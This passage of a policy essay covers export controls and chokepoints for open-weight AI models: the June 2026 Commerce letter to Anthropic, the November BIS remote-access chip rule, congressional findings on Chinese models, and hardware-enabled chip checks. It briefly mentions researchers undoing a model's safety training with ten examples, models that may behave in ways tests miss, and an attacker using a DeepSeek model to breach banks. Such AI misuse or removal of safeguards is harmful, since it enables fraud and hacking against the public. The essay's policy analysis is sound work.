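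Running costs have fallen even faster. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Someone who wants to misuse a large model but can't afford to run one this year may be able to rent one next year.

### Hosts, landlords and chip sellers

Companies that sell hosted inference can see the most about how models are used, because every request and answer passes through their computers. Much ordinary use goes through them. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States.

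A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it doesn't normally read what the model writes. It can check customers before renting to them, as banks do, and US rules already require this in some cases. For example, the conditions for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, require the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Such checks can catch a company on a sanctions list, but a fraudster who rents one server under someone else's identity is harder to spot.

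Of the companies involved in running a model, chip makers are the fewest. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia began holding its cloud partners to a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. One supplier could set terms this way for data centers in many countries. But after a sale, the chip maker normally can't see where the chip is or what it is doing. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

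Some users don't need any of these suppliers for their daily work. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, told its reporters that it had retrained Alibaba's Qwen and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. A criminal group with enough money could do the same.

### The June letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which showed how quickly a government can act on a hosted model. Chris McGuire, speaking on ChinaTalk, called it an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish such a letter or invite comments first.

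The letter relied partly on the concept of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, US law may treat this as sending the technology to the colleague's home country. The letter therefore covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

It is doubtful that the idea applies to customers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a deemed export requires someone to release the technology, and under a 2016 rule potential access isn't enough if it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had also concluded in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export.

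Anthropic's customers had no warning. One of them, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the lawsuit and reports that the department allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. The law firm also warns that if BIS can regulate remote access to a model, it could regulate many other cloud products that foreigners use.

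The administration lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) recounts this and says the controls were hard to sustain because people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the letter, and a commentary in Lawfare describes users turning to open models. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GLM-5.2 was well behind Anthropic's best models at hacking, and the government also faced a lawsuit and many angry customers.

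Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it regardless of what either government decided. Controls on closed models may therefore have made open ones more attractive, though Chinese models were already gaining users because they were cheap.

### Where export rules can reach open weights

Khawam begins his case for using export controls "only at the right chokepoints" with the June letter. The letter worked, in the narrow sense, because Anthropic still held the weights. Once a model is public, nobody has that control over it, and US export rules generally don't cover published technology.

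Earlier US policy made the same distinction. A January 2025 rule created an export-control category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but it covered only closed models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally removed the category in November 2026.

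Under Khawam's test, a government can usefully act at two points. The first is before a developer publishes a model, when one company still controls the file, but Washington can do this only to developers within its reach, and Z.ai is outside it. The second is after publication, when a government can act on the machines that run the model. The November 2026 rule applies to those machines, but it is meant to limit what Chinese companies can do, not to prevent fraud or hacking by people who download their models.

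### The November rule on rented chips

The United States has long banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

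Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or in certain other countries under a US arms embargo, or owned by companies based there.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how many calculations the chips can do per second, adjusted for the precision of the numbers.
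- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites.
- The rule also covers a later change of use, even if the data center bought the chips for other customers.
- Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Sellers also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Overseas data centers that serve companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This gives the authorities a way to check the customers of overseas cloud hosts.

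An H200 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit of 12 million units is about 760 chips. A server with eight H200s can run GLM-5.3, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips at one foreign data center to run about 95 copies of the model without crossing the limit. A fraud gang based in Europe could rent as many chips as it liked. The rule makes it harder to train new models abroad or serve millions of customers, but it doesn't affect someone who needs only one copy.

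AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of the same name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm thinks Chinese labs may move their training to China and run their models overseas. It also estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, which would give the labs hardware for training there.

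If the rule slows Chinese labs, the next powerful open model may come later, which would give defenders more time to fix software. But the rule may not slow them much, since DeepSeek built its R1 model while American chip controls were in force.

### Finding out who uses Chinese models

Members of Congress worry instead that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open models. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China reported that American companies already use the models widely but that much of the use is "hard to track".

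The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Years after the first warnings about that equipment, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models could be harder to find than radios on masts, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without mentioning the original. The gaps in Hugging Face's records of parent models make this fear reasonable. The committees requested documents from only three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so the requests illustrate the problem but are a poor measure of its extent.

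The committees also found that companies choose the models for their price, their quality and the freedom to adapt them, and say no American open model matches them at that price. They accuse Chinese developers of training their own models on the answers of American ones, and warn that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The recommendations come in five groups:

1. Build an American alternative.
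2. Know what is running.
3. Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
4. Impose costs on those who illicitly copy the abilities of American models.
5. Set durable rules and work with allies.

The third group takes up the most space. Most of this work doesn't require control of the files, and better defences help no matter which model an attacker uses.

The Trump administration has discussed a narrower idea. Reuters reported on 20 November that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, and it was unclear how much support it had. The aim is to discourage companies from using the models by embarrassing them, without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. The plan could also embarrass the government, since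 Reuters had found an Alibaba model on a federal website in September.

A disclosure rule would help a bank that wants to know which models its suppliers run, but criminals would ignore it. The rule would also need to define exactly which models count, because a company might unknowingly use a model that someone else trained on Qwen's answers.

### Whether limits push users out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to open models can make people less safe. He says people who lose legitimate access turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers with weaker rules, or smuggled chips, and the authorities lose sight of activity they could previously have checked. The poorest countries would suffer most, according to Gomes, who cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 host regions with AI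 chips. Downloading a small model is therefore often the only way to have one under local control.

Gomes's evidence supports part of his argument. The smuggling cases show that chip controls create a black market, and Downing reports that the illicit price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. But a high price means that many buyers go without. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those were public tools, so the survey is evidence that staff get round workplace bans, not that limits on open weights drive people to worse places. Displacement can also be partial, as it was for film piracy. To test his argument, someone would have to compare how much misuse stops with how much moves out of sight, and no one seems to have done that.

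Gomes's alternative is to put checks into the chips. He builds on a proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), in which a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks how people use it. The second processor could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a given size, without revealing the data. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
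2. The most capable models run only as registered copies, which the chip can verify.
3. Chips report at intervals that they are following the rules. If one misses a report, its abilities are reduced but it doesn't shut down.

Chips without a constant connection could carry a licence that expires and needs renewing. Gomes wants an international body, similar in function to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the system. He admits that the system would not cover older chips for years and that the main difficulty is getting manufacturers to take part.

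Two of Gomes's rules fit poorly with open weights. A record of large training runs would not include an experiment he cites, in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Letting a model run only as a registered copy would prevent people from freely copying and running it, which is what makes weights open. The rules would do more to reveal who is training a new frontier model than to stop misuse of an old one, and people wouldn't need an AI chip at all for small models.

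Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that without competition from open models, a few closed providers would have too much power. It adds that customers can often save money in the long run by running their own model, and that some uses need a model that runs locally, such as a rescue drone that can't wait for a distant data center or stop during an outage. It compares a ban on Chinese models to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers took over markets abroad.

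As an example of defensive use, Brookings cites Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Brookings is less convincing when it says there is little or no evidence for the alleged security threats. It published that on 10 August, before GLM-5.3 was released. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

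Many in the industry share Brookings' view. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, while some proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese ones, according to another Lawfare commentary. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

### Comparison with the spam sellers' banks

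Card payments were a good place to act against spam because the banks were few, slow to replace and able to see each sale. None of the places where people run open models has all three advantages:

| Who could refuse | How few | Time to replace them | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam seller's bank | Three for over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks | Each sale, and brand owners' complaints |
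| Hosted inference company | Dozens | Minutes | Requests and answers |
| Cloud company renting out machines | A few large ones, many small ones | Hours or days | The customer and the number of chips |
| Chip maker | One dominant designer | Months for a large cluster, no need for one on a small model | Very little after the sale |

Chip makers are few and hard to replace, but they can't tell whether a hospital or a fraud gang is using their chips. Their power is useful against large projects run by known companies but works poorly against individual misusers, who need few chips and can buy them second-hand.

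Companies that host open models can see harmful requests as they come in, but a customer dropped by one host can get exactly the same model from another, because the weights are public. Common rules for the large hosts would help, especially if they shared the details of customers they had dropped for serious abuse, but a host outside the agreement could still take those customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control and recommends several layers, including controls on access to hosted models.

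The brand owners' method could work on the less careful hosts. An investigator could open an account, ask for working ransomware and keep the answer as evidence for a complaint, much as the software company kept its receipts. If the host ignored the complaint, the investigator could take the evidence to its suppliers, which probably include a cloud company and a card payment processor. They could act on it without reading anyone's requests.

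Close inspection would also drive away some honest customers. Many companies choose open models because they don't want a supplier to read their data. If hosts stored every request in case an investigator asked for it, more of those companies would run the model themselves, as Thomson Reuters does, and the hosts would see less of how models are used.
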